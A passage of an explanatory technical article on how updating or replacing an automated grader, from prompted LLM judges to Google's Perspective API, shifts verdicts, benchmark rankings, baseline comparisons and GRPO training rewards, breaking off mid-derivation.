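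Zhang and Yang used the second scoring pass to check how repeatable the shift in each proposal's score was. They measured the gap between each proposal's old and new scores twice and correlated the two measurements. The correlation was 0.81 for Gemma 4 but only 0.25 for Qwen. Gemma 4's shifts on particular proposals are therefore stable, while much of the reshuffling beyond Qwen's overall leniency would change if the proposals were scored again.

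### Newer graders are not always stricter

Zhang and Yang argued against the common assumption that a newer grader will be harsher. The change from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 is a clear counterexample.

Two pairs of models served through APIs gave opposite results. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 SD on the anchors, where the average score fell from 5.96 to 5.25, and by 0.73 SD on the 220-proposal pool. At the same pass mark, 12.5% of verdicts changed on the anchors and 33% on the pool. The anchors understated the change for this pair but had overstated it for Gemma, so a small constructed set can mislead in either direction.

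Other studies indicate how much of that 33% could be noise. Shahriari and colleagues had a grader repeat its pass-or-fail verdicts on medical and scientific rubrics, and about 5% of verdicts differed between runs. On criteria that some answers passed and others failed, 9.5% to 14% differed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two graders that chose the better of two answers reversed about 14% of their choices on a rerun. They were almost perfectly consistent on many questions and close to random on others. These studies used different tasks, so their rates can't simply be subtracted from the 33%, but they make it unlikely that noise explains most of the disagreement.

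The other API pair came from DeepSeek. Replacing V4 Flash with the more capable V4 Pro made scores 0.42 SD more lenient on the same anchors with the same prompt, raising the average from 4.75 to 5.48. V4 Pro is a higher tier rather than a later release, and Zhang and Yang did not rescore the wider pool with it. They treat both API results as descriptive because providers can change the models they serve.

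The replacement grader was stricter in two of the five pairs, though one of those results is tentative, and more lenient in the other three. Five pairs chosen by one research team don't show how often each outcome happens.

Models of the same generation may still share a tendency. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which several graders looked for the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. Two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with GPT-5.5 or the older o3. The GPT-6 models tended to name an early step, while the older models more often reported no mistake. The GPT-6 models also flagged decoys, so some of the extra faults they found were not real, and strictness alone does not explain the difference.

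Teams often have to replace a grader with a model from another company. Zhang and Yang also compared models across families, using the scores that all six open-weight models gave the same 220 proposals. Across the 12 cross-family pairs, switching graders replaced 40% to 77% of the proposals in the top 30% and changed the verdict at the pass mark for up to 59% of all proposals. Moving from Qwen 3.6 to Gemma 4, both current models, replaced 40% of the top 30% and shifted the average score by 0.82 SD. Updates within a family replaced 34% to 52% in the same analysis.

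### Why identical facts did not close the gap

The two versions may score differently because the newer one's training data included information that the older one's lacked, such as a description of a particular dataset. If that were the whole explanation, giving both versions the same facts should make their scores match.

Zhang and Yang tried this with Qwen and Gemma on 128 proposals. Phi-4, a model from a third family, compiled a packet of five or six neutral facts about each proposal, and both versions received the same packet. For a proposal on contextual bandits (problems in which an algorithm learns which action suits which situation), the packet named the algorithm to be modified and the four datasets for testing it. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 SD, and the data rule out a reduction of 0.14 SD or more.

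Even this small effect seems to have come more from having a packet in the prompt than from the facts in it. In another condition, the packet contained only general statements about the field, such as a definition of reinforcement learning. These placebo packets moved the gap toward zero by 0.11 SD for Gemma and 0.17 SD for Qwen, more than the real facts did, though only the Qwen result was statistically significant.

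The experiment is a limited test of the knowledge explanation. The packets covered only about 5% of the risk factors that reviewers had identified, because Zhang and Yang deliberately excluded evaluative content. In the example they print, the facts mostly restate the proposal, which both graders already had. The result shows that neutral background of this kind does not restore the old scores. An expert's account of a proposal's real weaknesses might do more to restore them, but the experiment did not test that.

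Zhang and Yang came closer with certificates, short notes naming a proposal's defects, which covered 29% of the risk factors. The certificates appeared to narrow the gap for Qwen but made little difference for Gemma, and a preregistered repeat with Mistral found no effect. Zhang and Yang also gave clean proposals certificates written for other proposals. Qwen 3.5 lowered its scores by 0.95 points and Qwen 3.6 by only 0.30, so the update had made the grader less easily swayed by authoritative but irrelevant criticism.

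In the model, supplying facts can only bring the ratings z(x) closer together. It doesn't change the weights, the offset or the conversion into a score, so any differences in these will remain.

The graders' written explanations suggest that both halves of the formula had changed. Another language model compared the old and new explanations for each proposal whose score had moved by at least one point. It recorded a change of mapping when the substance was the same and only the score differed. It did so for 46% of these proposals for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. For Gemma and Mistral, most large score changes came with a different list of defects, so the two versions had probably judged the proposals themselves differently, contrary to the formula's assumption of a common z(x). No human checked the coding, so the percentages are rough. Qwen 3.6 cited 0.77 more defects per proposal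 than its predecessor but still reached more favorable conclusions, which suggests that a grader that notices more faults isn't necessarily stricter.

### The same updates on code review

Zhang and Yang repeated the comparison on 48 short Python programs, half correct and half with an inserted bug. The same six models produced a different pattern.

| Version change | Shift on proposals (pool) | Shift on code | Separation on code, old → new |
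|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.08 SD more lenient, inconclusive | 4.9 → 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, inconclusive | 0.19 SD stricter, inconclusive | 1.61 → 4.64 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.79 SD more lenient | 1.66 → 1.50 |

Qwen's leniency almost disappeared. Mistral-Small 3.2, which had been nearly useless on proposals, worked as a grader of code. It was much more lenient than its predecessor, averaging 6.83 against 5.04. But its most common score made up only 31% of verdicts, and it distinguished correct programs from faulty ones almost as well as its predecessor did.

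The experiment does not identify the cause, but the model of grading allows this result. The function g_v may be flat over the range where most proposals fall and steep over the range where programs fall. A buggy program differs more plainly from a correct one than a weak proposal does from a decent one, so the programs' totals are probably further apart. The code rubric was also worded differently. Rewording the proposal prompt had already restored part of Mistral-Small 3.2's spread of scores, while changing the sampling temperature had not, which suggests that the failure depended on the combination of model and prompt.

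Changing the grading prompt alone can have just as large an effect. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* describes eight saved Gemini outputs that ChatGPT graded under three "judge versions". The average score out of 10 was 0 under the first version, 8 under the second and 10 under the third. The versions appear to differ in the grading prompt, so the result isn't evidence about model updates, and eight outputs is a very small sample.

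A team can't assume that an update will affect grading on one task the way it does on another. A team that had tested the Qwen update only on code would have seen almost no shift in verdicts and might then have trusted it to grade proposals.

### Equal accuracy with different verdicts

Yang and colleagues' results seem more reassuring at first. They compared four successive releases of the MiniMax model, from M2 to M2.7, on human-labeled datasets. Accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points between adjacent releases, and none of nine statistical tests showed a significant difference. They also tested Qwen3 models of different sizes and found robust gains only in the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. On one dataset, the 32-billion-parameter model was slightly less accurate than the smallest one.

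But accuracy, like a pass rate, can hide changed verdicts that offset each other. When only two verdicts are possible, every change either corrects an error or introduces one, and accuracy reflects only the difference between the two. The share of verdicts that change can be as small as the change in accuracy, if the changes all correct errors or all introduce them, or as large as the two graders' error rates added together, if the graders never err on the same output. MiniMax-M2.7 was 85.7% accurate on PandaLM, a set of 894 comparisons between two answers. Another grader with the same accuracy could disagree with it on anywhere from 0% to 28.6% of the comparisons.

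McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used, also misses changes that cancel out, because it checks only whether corrected errors outnumber new ones by more than chance would allow. Its approximate form is (c − i)² / (c + i), where c is the number of errors corrected and i the number introduced, and a value above 3.84 is significant. If an update corrects 90 errors and introduces 80, the statistic is only 0.59, although 170 verdicts have changed. A non-significant result is therefore good evidence that the new release was not much more accurate, but no evidence that it gave the same verdicts.

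Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, which they call "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". When results change with the grader, accuracy alone can't show whether the new grader is more capable, differently biased or weak on other kinds of example. One of their checks suggests that many verdicts were fragile. When they swapped the order of the two answers, MiniMax-M2.7 reversed 14.7% of its choices on a deliberately difficult dataset.

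Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models decide whether each of 600 answers to very hard exam questions matched the reference solution. They also varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning, which gave 60 graders with accuracies from 92.7% to 98.3%. Two graders that differed only in the model were on average 1.2 percentage points apart in accuracy but disagreed on 4.1% of the answers.

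On 47 ambiguous answers, the disagreement between graders was 36.5%. A high figure was expected, because these answers were classed as ambiguous on the basis that graders had disagreed about them. Changing only the amount of reasoning had no detectable effect on accuracy but switched 13.5% of the verdicts on these answers. Perhaps much of that is ordinary noise. The choice of model had a much larger effect.

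Equally accurate graders could also make opposite kinds of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured what share of each grader's errors consisted of accepting a wrong answer. On 124 answers where nearly all the graders agreed, the share was 0% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A team that replaced GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.7 Flash could keep the same accuracy but go from rejecting some good answers to accepting some bad ones. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so bias toward the same model family may partly explain the result. The comparison is also between models from different companies, not successive releases. The correct labels came partly from the graders' own majority, so the accuracy figures are less certain than the changes in verdict.

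Graders can also differ in which outputs get unstable verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a test of four graders on safety policies that were reworded without changing their meaning. For every pair of graders, of the outputs whose verdicts flipped for at least one grader, less than a fifth flipped for both. A team that double-checks the cases where its old grader's verdicts were unstable would therefore be checking mostly the wrong cases after a replacement.

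Losses can also be concentrated in one subject, as in Cacioli's work on exam questions. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points. The newer model did reliably better on 15.3% of questions and reliably worse on 12.7%, and the questions it lost were disproportionately about law. Randomly relabeling the versions could produce as many losses, so this example is weaker evidence than the one for Llama, where the losses were concentrated in physics. If the pattern carries over to grading, a team whose rubric concerns legal advice could be worse off with a grader that has improved overall.

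### When a change is a correction

A defender of upgrades can argue that all these flips are improvements because the old grader misapplied the criterion and the new one applies it properly. On this view, a team should want different outputs to pass.

Zhang and Yang's results support this. Separation between clean and flawed anchors rose sharply for both Qwen and Gemma. The direction of each shift also fits the old grader's errors. Qwen 3.5 had scored clean proposals too low, and its successor was more lenient, while Gemma 3 had scored flawed proposals too high, and its successor was stricter on the anchors. Of the six open-weight graders, Gemma 4 also agreed best with human reviewers' soundness scores, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others.

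The argument doesn't hold in general, though, because Mistral-Small 3.2 separated clean from flawed proposals less well than its predecessor did. GPT-5.5 became considerably stricter, but its separation fell from 3.52 to 3.11.

Better separation also does not show what happened to the rest of the pool. The measure compares 12 clean proposals with 12 flawed ones, which Zhang and Yang chose for the contrast, while most of the competition for a place in the top 30% is among proposals that differ less clearly. Gemma 4 may well be right to mark down the weakest third, but its choice between two respectable proposals could still reflect a preference that reviewers would not share. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 scored longer proposals, and those it recognized from their titles, relatively higher than Gemma 3 did. Shortening the text did not change the gap between the versions, so length itself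 is probably not the cause. They did not run an equivalent test for recognition on this pair at a useful scale, and a model that has already seen a published paper may be giving it credit for its reputation.

Showing that a change is a correction requires a reference that neither grader produced. Only the changed verdicts need checking, because the unchanged ones can't favor either version. Under the doctor criterion, 170 replies changed verdict, and physicians could judge these without knowing which grader gave which verdict. If neither grader is better, the physicians will agree with the new one on about 85 replies, and chance will seldom push the number above 98. If they agree with it on 140, the update has corrected 140 errors and introduced 30. The result holds for replies of that kind under that prompt, as the code-review experiment shows.

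The human reference also has limits. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas on two occasions. Each researcher rated one unchanged idea both times, and the two ratings of its overall quality agreed only moderately, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. The importance that the researchers attached to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change significantly either. Zhang and Yang cite the study alongside work on unstable graders, but it measured the stability of human raters.

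Zhang, Wang and Chen also fitted a language-model evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to select new ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the unchanged idea's score rose by more, so the gain was not evidence of progress. A new grader could likewise appear better than its predecessor only because the people supplying the reference had become more generous. Collecting fresh labels for both graders' verdicts at the same time avoids this, and having several people judge each output reduces the noise.

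Labeling cannot always show that a change is a correction, because people sometimes disagree about what the criterion requires. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Human raters agreed more closely about sentiment than about toxicity. Changing one design choice, such as the model or the rating scale, moved the average score by more than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale in 3% of cases for sentiment and 28% for toxicity. The reply that suggests a pulled muscle, and a doctor if the pain persists, could divide a panel of physicians in the same way. If half think it meets the criterion and half do not, a pass from the old grader and a fail from the new one are both consistent with a defensible reading. The rubric's owner then has to decide which reading was intended and write it into the criterion.

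## The Perspective API: one definition of toxicity, changing scores

For almost ten years, many researchers relied on one grader, Google's Perspective API, to judge whether text was toxic, even though people disagree about what counts as toxic. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched the service in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. A website's software sends it text and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Jigsaw barely changed this definition over the years, but it repeatedly retrained the model that produces the scores.

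The service is free, and by February 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Around that time its engineers noticed sudden spikes in traffic, which OODA Loop's *Google's Jigsaw was trying to fight toxic speech with AI* (2023) traces to AI developers, including Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google itself, who wanted to know how toxic their models' outputs were.

Users decide which score counts as a fail. Researchers usually call a text toxic if it scores above 0.5. A plugin for comment sections, described in Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, rejects comments above 0.8 unless the site's owner changes the setting. A comment that scores 0.6 can therefore count as toxic in a research paper but be accepted on a news site, even when both use the same version of the model.

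### How a trained classifier differs from a prompted grader

Perspective is a classifier, which learns to score text from examples that people have labeled. *perspective package*, the documentation for an R tool that calls the service, describes an early version as a neural network trained on hundreds of thousands of comments. The definition of toxicity affects the score only through the labels, because it isn't part of the request, and the labels did not follow it exactly. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the labeling instructions accepted either.

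Perspective's users could change only the threshold, whereas a rubric's owner can rewrite an ambiguous criterion, because a prompted grader receives the criterion with every request. A prompted grader's scores also vary randomly between runs, but a classifier like Perspective normally gives the same text the same score every time, so a changed score is good evidence that the model has changed.

The provider of a grader can change the model while the written definition stays the same, whether the grader is a classifier like Perspective or a language model. The size and direction of the changes in Perspective's scores depended on how Jigsaw retrained its classifier, so they are little help in predicting how updating a language model would change its scores.

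Perspective's users could not pin a version or look up which one had produced a score. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, announced some updates in an online group but said that it could not announce them all and that scores might change without notice. By contrast, Google Cloud told users of its text-recognition service in *Service announcements* (2021) that a new model would change the distribution of confidence scores, and gave them 90 days to test it first.

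### The same prompts in 2020 and 2023

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of the unannounced updates by rescoring old text. They first used RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset for testing whether language models write toxic text. It contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a prompt for a model to continue and the original continuation. Perspective had scored all of this text before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it with Perspective in February 2023.

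The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49% reduction, but by their own counts it is 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, so roughly one prompt in ten changed verdict. Because nearly all the changes were in one direction, the number of toxic prompts fell by almost as many as had changed verdict, and anyone who had regraded the dataset would have noticed the drop.

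The effect also depended on the threshold. The dataset's creators had used Perspective's scores to pick about 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the scale, but after the regrading the quarters no longer held similar numbers.

| Toxicity score of the full sentence | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
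| 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 and above | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of sentences classified as toxic halved with a threshold of 0.5 and fell by 79% with a threshold of 0.75. A website that rejected only the highest-scoring comments could therefore have seen rejections fall by a larger percentage than a researcher's lower threshold would suggest.

These figures probably overstate how much the updates changed the scores of ordinary text. Very toxic sentences are rare on the web, so a search for 25,000 high-scoring sentences also collects many that the classifier scored too high. A later version with different errors will give those sentences lower scores, even if it does not score text lower in general.

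The largest individual changes look like corrections of such mistakes. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" scored 0.87 in 2020 and 0.01 in 2023. The beginning of a sentence explaining that arthropods are invertebrates fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The newer version also caught compound swear words that the older one had missed, and one prompt containing such a word rose from 0.11 to 0.89. Changing the threshold could not restore the old verdicts, because the football sentence used to score higher than the prompt with the swear word and now scores lower.

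The extreme cases don't show whether the other 10,000 or so changes were improvements. Many of those prompts contained words such as "black", "white" and "sex". Early versions of Perspective gave high scores to harmless sentences that named an identity. Jigsaw was trying to fix this, so lower scores may often be right. But Pozzobon and colleagues did not ask people to judge the changed prompts, and some of them may be insults that the new version misses.

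An earlier check found less change. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) compared Perspective's scores for a set of phrases in August 2017 with its scores about three years later. Some of the specific errors had gone, but the results were otherwise very similar. Either the bigger changes came after 2020 or the list of phrases was too short to reveal them.

### Why 13 changed values moved 24 models

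Pozzobon and colleagues next regraded part of HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford benchmark that keeps adding models. In its toxicity test, each model generates five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The main measure is the toxic fraction, the share of continuations that Perspective scores as toxic. HELM graded each model's text when the model was added and then kept the result.

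By April 2023 the benchmark was about six months old and covered 37 models. Regrading their saved text changed the toxic fraction on the toxic prompts for 13 models, but 24 models changed rank, so at least 11 changed rank even though their own toxic fractions stayed the same. The table shows five of the 37 models, with rank 1 for the least toxic.

| Model | Toxic fraction, original → regraded | Rank, original → regraded |
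|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 → 0.090 | 35 → 23 |
| OpenAI davinci | 0.105 → 0.100 | 34 → 33 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104 → 0.095 | 32 → 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 → 0.101 | 31 → 34 |
| Microsoft TNLGv2 7B | 0.096 → 0.096 | 30 → 32 |

The models originally ranked 23rd to 35th had toxic fractions between 0.091 and 0.107, so neighbors were about 0.0013 apart on average. A drop of 0.017 therefore moved text-curie-001 past 12 models, each of which lost a place unless its own value also fell. Text-davinci-002 lost three places because the three models in the table that had ranked below it now had lower values.

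Such small gaps were unreliable even without a change of grader. A toxic fraction of 0.1 measured on 5,000 continuations has a standard error of about 0.004, roughly three times the average gap between neighbors, and the toxic prompts are only part of the test. The ranks in this part of the table are therefore weak evidence of which model is more toxic. But a company using the published ranks to choose between the models would have seen text-curie-001 near the bottom in one version and in the middle in the other.

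The order at the top hardly changed, and Cohere's models held most of the leading places before and after regrading. All four authors worked for Cohere or its research lab, but the regrading did not help the company much. Models that had joined HELM recently kept their values, as expected from a grader with almost no random variation. Models that had joined earlier usually looked less toxic after regrading, so HELM had in effect been using a stricter grader for its older entries.

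The verdict also depends on which score is used, because Perspective scores both the whole text and passages within it. RealToxicityPrompts uses the score for the whole text, and HELM uses the score of the first passage. The same continuation can therefore get different verdicts under the two procedures, even if both call Perspective on the same day.

### Mixing old and new scores

Tests based on RealToxicityPrompts use the grader twice. Researchers first use Perspective's scores to sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic, because models tend to write more toxic text after a toxic prompt. Perspective then scores the continuations, and researchers report the results separately for each group of prompts. Most researchers get new scores for the continuations but take the prompt scores from the published dataset, so the two sets of scores come from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon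 and colleagues consider this practice incorrect, though it was standard.

Sorting prompts with the old version and scoring continuations with the new one makes models look less toxic than using one version for both. Suppose the old version labels 20,000 prompts toxic and 80,000 non-toxic, and the new version moves 10,000 of the toxic prompts to the non-toxic group. Suppose the new version also rates 16% of continuations as toxic for prompts that stay in the toxic group, 6% for prompts that move, and 2% for prompts that were already in the non-toxic group.

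| Who sorts the prompts | Toxic continuations after toxic prompts | Toxic continuations after non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 11% | 2% |
| New version | 16% | 2.4% |

Both percentages rise even though no continuation's verdict changes. The 10,000 prompts that move from the toxic group to the non-toxic group are less toxic than the rest of the first group and more toxic than the rest of the second, so moving them raises both averages.

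In the published HELM results, text-curie-001 had a toxic fraction of 0.107 on toxic prompts. The fraction was 0.090 when the new version of the Perspective API regraded the continuations but the old sorting of prompts was kept, and 0.128 when the new version also sorted the prompts. The published result therefore looks too harsh or too lenient depending on which version sorted the prompts. On non-toxic prompts, the fraction also rose, from 0.017 to 0.021, when the new version did the sorting.

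The same problem affects the study's most widely quoted result, the model's rise from 35th to 23rd place. The original rank was out of date, and the corrected one still is in part, because it comes from regraded continuations sorted by the old prompt scores. By the values Pozzobon and colleagues list for consistent grading, the model would rank about 27th.

The same mistake can happen with prompted graders whenever a pipeline uses verdicts in two places. A team might use an old grader to choose the difficult cases for a test and a new one to mark the answers. If the two graders disagree about which cases are difficult, the score on "difficult cases" will depend on which grader chose them, even if the marking stays the same.

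### Comparing a new method with old baselines

Researchers who propose a way to make models less toxic usually compare it with earlier methods, called baselines. To save work, they often copy the baselines' scores from earlier papers. Pozzobon and colleagues examined one such case, UDDIA, a method from late 2022 that adjusts a model's choice of words as it writes. The baseline results in the UDDIA paper came from a 2021 paper on another method, DExperts.

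The main measure was expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest Perspective score among a model's 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. UDDIA scored 33.2% in its paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective a few months after a conference accepted the paper, the figure was 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop.

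If someone had presented that text in 2023 as the output of a new method and compared its score with UDDIA's published one, the new method would have appeared to reduce toxicity by 9.6 percentage points, even though it was identical to UDDIA. Any later paper that graded its own outputs but copied UDDIA's 33.2% would have had an advantage of about the same size.

UDDIA seems to have benefited in the same way in its own published comparison. When Pozzobon and colleagues regraded all the methods together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the baselines than it had in that comparison. DAPT, an older method that trains a model further on non-toxic text, looked less toxic. Most of the other baselines kept their relative positions. Some of UDDIA's apparent lead probably came from the change of grader, though it may still reduce toxicity.

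Because Perspective's scores mostly fell over time, comparisons with baseline scores copied from earlier papers tended to favor newer methods, and a series of papers could have reported steady progress when there was none. If Jigsaw's updates had made the classifier stricter, copying baselines would have hidden real progress.

### Regrading as a remedy

Pozzobon and colleagues ask the companies that run such services to number their model versions and tell users about every update. They ask researchers to publish the text their models generated, with its scores, the code and the date of grading. They also recommend that anyone comparing a new method with an old one regrade the old method's text, or treat the old scores as out of date if the text isn't available.

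For benchmarks like HELM, they recommend a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the maintainers regrade whenever they add a model. If the control set's results have changed, the maintainers should regrade every earlier model too. If they can't regrade a model, they should mark its old result as outdated or remove it. Regrading requires only the saved text, so it remains possible after a company has withdrawn the model that generated it.

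The proposal suits Perspective well because regrading is free and scores vary so little at random that even a small change suggests an update. Maintainers should compare the scores text by text as well as on average. With a prompted grader, they would also have to allow for the rerun floor before using the control set as an anchor set.

Regrading puts all the results on the newest version's scale. It can't bring back the old verdicts, and it works only while the service is running.

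### The service closes

Jigsaw will shut down the Perspective API on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw accepted requests for access and larger quotas only until February 2026, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After the closure, nobody outside Google will be able to regrade an old baseline or score a new model's text on Perspective's scale.

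Some software will need changes before then. The documentation for garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses, lists several detectors that call Perspective. Coral's plugin skips the toxicity check if it gets no answer within 300 milliseconds, so a site that still uses the plugin could publish comments without that check after the service goes offline.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it against other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. Hartmann and colleagues attribute Perspective's popularity to its price, its speed, its coverage of 18 languages and Google's name. Once benchmarks such as RealToxicityPrompts and HELM had adopted it, researchers also needed it to compare their results with earlier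 ones. But unannounced retraining had made many of those comparisons unreliable.

Hartmann and colleagues responded to Perspective's closure by archiving its scores. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, they used Perspective to score 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, and published scores for about 5.9 million texts. Future researchers can run another grader on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's, but the archive can't supply scores for new text. The service doesn't report its version, so Hartmann and colleagues could record only the time of each request. If Jigsaw updated the model during those three months, the archive contains scores from more than one version.

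*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* argues that researchers should own the tools they measure with. It sets out ten requirements for a successor, including a citable version for every release, open weights and training data, separate tests for each language, and funding that doesn't depend on one institution. The successor should also be independent of the models it evaluates, because if the same tool filters a model's training data and grades the finished model, the tool's errors will go undetected. One precedent for shared ownership is Dynabench, a platform for testing models, which Meta handed to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release its model versions and labeling guidelines, which would let others run the old graders again.

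Their paper only proposes such a system, and they have not built one or estimated its cost. They accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain its model, because slurs and coded insults change. A classifier frozen in 2017 would have missed newer ones. With versioning, moderators could move to the newest model while researchers finish a comparison on an older one.

None of the alternatives that Hartmann and colleagues examined meets their requirements on both versions and definitions. Detoxify is an open classifier trained on data that Jigsaw released, and it covers only seven languages. OpenAI's free moderation service offers only an alias, omni-moderation-latest, and a fixed list of categories. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have open weights and take the definition from a prompt. Hartmann and colleagues object that people keep no better track of prompts than Jigsaw did of its models, but a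 team can avoid this problem by saving both the weights and the prompt.

Many websites will probably choose a general language model instead. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, a user asked whether to replace Perspective with one, and the answer was yes. Another user had found Gemini 2.0 Flash inadequate for moderating their community, and was told that it was several versions behind and that they should try the current one.

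## What a changed grader does to a training run

When a grader is only used to score finished text, as Perspective was for HELM, anyone who kept the text can regrade it. In a training run, the verdicts also determine what the model learns to write, so replacing the grader changes the trained model, and regrading old text doesn't undo that. The size of the effect depends on how the training method turns verdicts into updates, and some shifts in a grader's scores have no effect.

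### From rewards to advantages

A common method for training on graded criteria is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. ("Policy" here means the model in training, not the enforced policy of a grader.) Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, used it to train models on medical conversations from HealthBench, among other material. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, eight in their case, and the grader's verdicts give answer i a reward r_i. The training program then computes an advantage for each answer:

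A_i = (r_i − mean) / SD

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. To a first approximation, the group moves the model's weights in the direction

Σ A_i g_i

where g_i is the direction that most increases the probability of answer i.

Suppose a new grader multiplies every score by a positive number a and adds a constant b. The mean becomes a·mean + b and the standard deviation becomes a·SD, so

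A'_i = (a·r_i + b − a·mean − b) / (a·SD) = A_i

An origin change, which shifts every score by the same amount, therefore has no effect on training if the reward is the grader's raw score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SetGRPO* on saved groups of answers. When they transformed the rewards in several ways, such as doubling them and adding one, the updates pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before.

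The cancellation works only if a and b are the same for every answer in a group, though they can differ between prompts. It also fails if the reward includes anything besides the grader's score. For example, if the program subtracts a length penalty, a grader that halves all its scores doubles the penalty's relative weight.

A pass mark also makes training sensitive to a uniform shift in scores. Suppose eight answers score 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and the reward is 1 for a score of at least 6 and 0 otherwise. Six answers pass. If a new grader scores every answer one point lower, only four pass. The advantage of the two answers that used to score 6 falls from +0.58 to −1, so training now discourages them instead of encouraging them. If the raw scores were the rewards, the shift would leave every advantage unchanged.

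Each criterion in a rubric reward has a pass mark, because the grader must decide whether the answer meets it. If the grader becomes slightly stricter about what counts as "met", only the answers that barely met a criterion lose points, so rewards don't all fall by the same amount.

### One flip in a group of eight

When each reward is either 1 or 0 and a share p of the group passes, a passing answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a failing one has −√(p/(1 − p)).

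| Answers that pass, out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers get the same verdict, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal. (The standard deviation is then zero as well, and programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

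Because the answers share a mean and a standard deviation, changing one verdict changes all eight advantages. If the old grader passes one answer and the new grader passes that answer and one more, the advantage of the original pass drops from 2.65 to 1.73. The advantage of the six answers that still fail drops from −0.38 to −0.58, so training pushes them down harder even though their verdicts haven't changed. If the new grader instead fails the only answer that used to pass, the group no longer provides a training signal.

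Two opposite flips can also leave the pass rate unchanged while changing what the model learns. Suppose four of eight replies pass the doctor criterion, including one that sends a user with chest pain to the emergency room. The new grader fails that reply and passes the one that suggests a pulled muscle. The pass rate is still 50%, but the good reply's advantage has gone from +1 to −1 and the dangerous reply's from −1 to +1. A chart of average reward, which most teams watch during a run, would not show the change.

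Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel out a criterion's weight in the rubric. If the eight answers differ on only one criterion, their advantages are the same whether that criterion is worth 0.28 of the reward or 0.01. A changed verdict on a trivial criterion can then redirect the update for the whole group.

Some flips have no effect on training. If the old grader passes all eight answers to a prompt on a criterion and the new one fails all eight, every reward falls by the same amount. The advantages don't change, so the model learns the same thing even though turnover on that criterion is 100%. To predict the effect on training, a team therefore needs to compare the two graders' verdicts on several answers to the same prompt, because turnover measured on one answer per prompt doesn't show whether the new grader would flip all of a prompt's answers or only some.

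### Where the rewards lead

Advantages describe a single step. A standard result describes where training would end up if it continued until nothing more could be gained. It concerns training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, known as the reference. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then tries to maximize

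E_π[r(x)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(x) is the probability that the model writes output x (not the chance that x passes), E_π is the average over the model's outputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Define

π*(x) = π_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(x) and substituting the result turns the objective into

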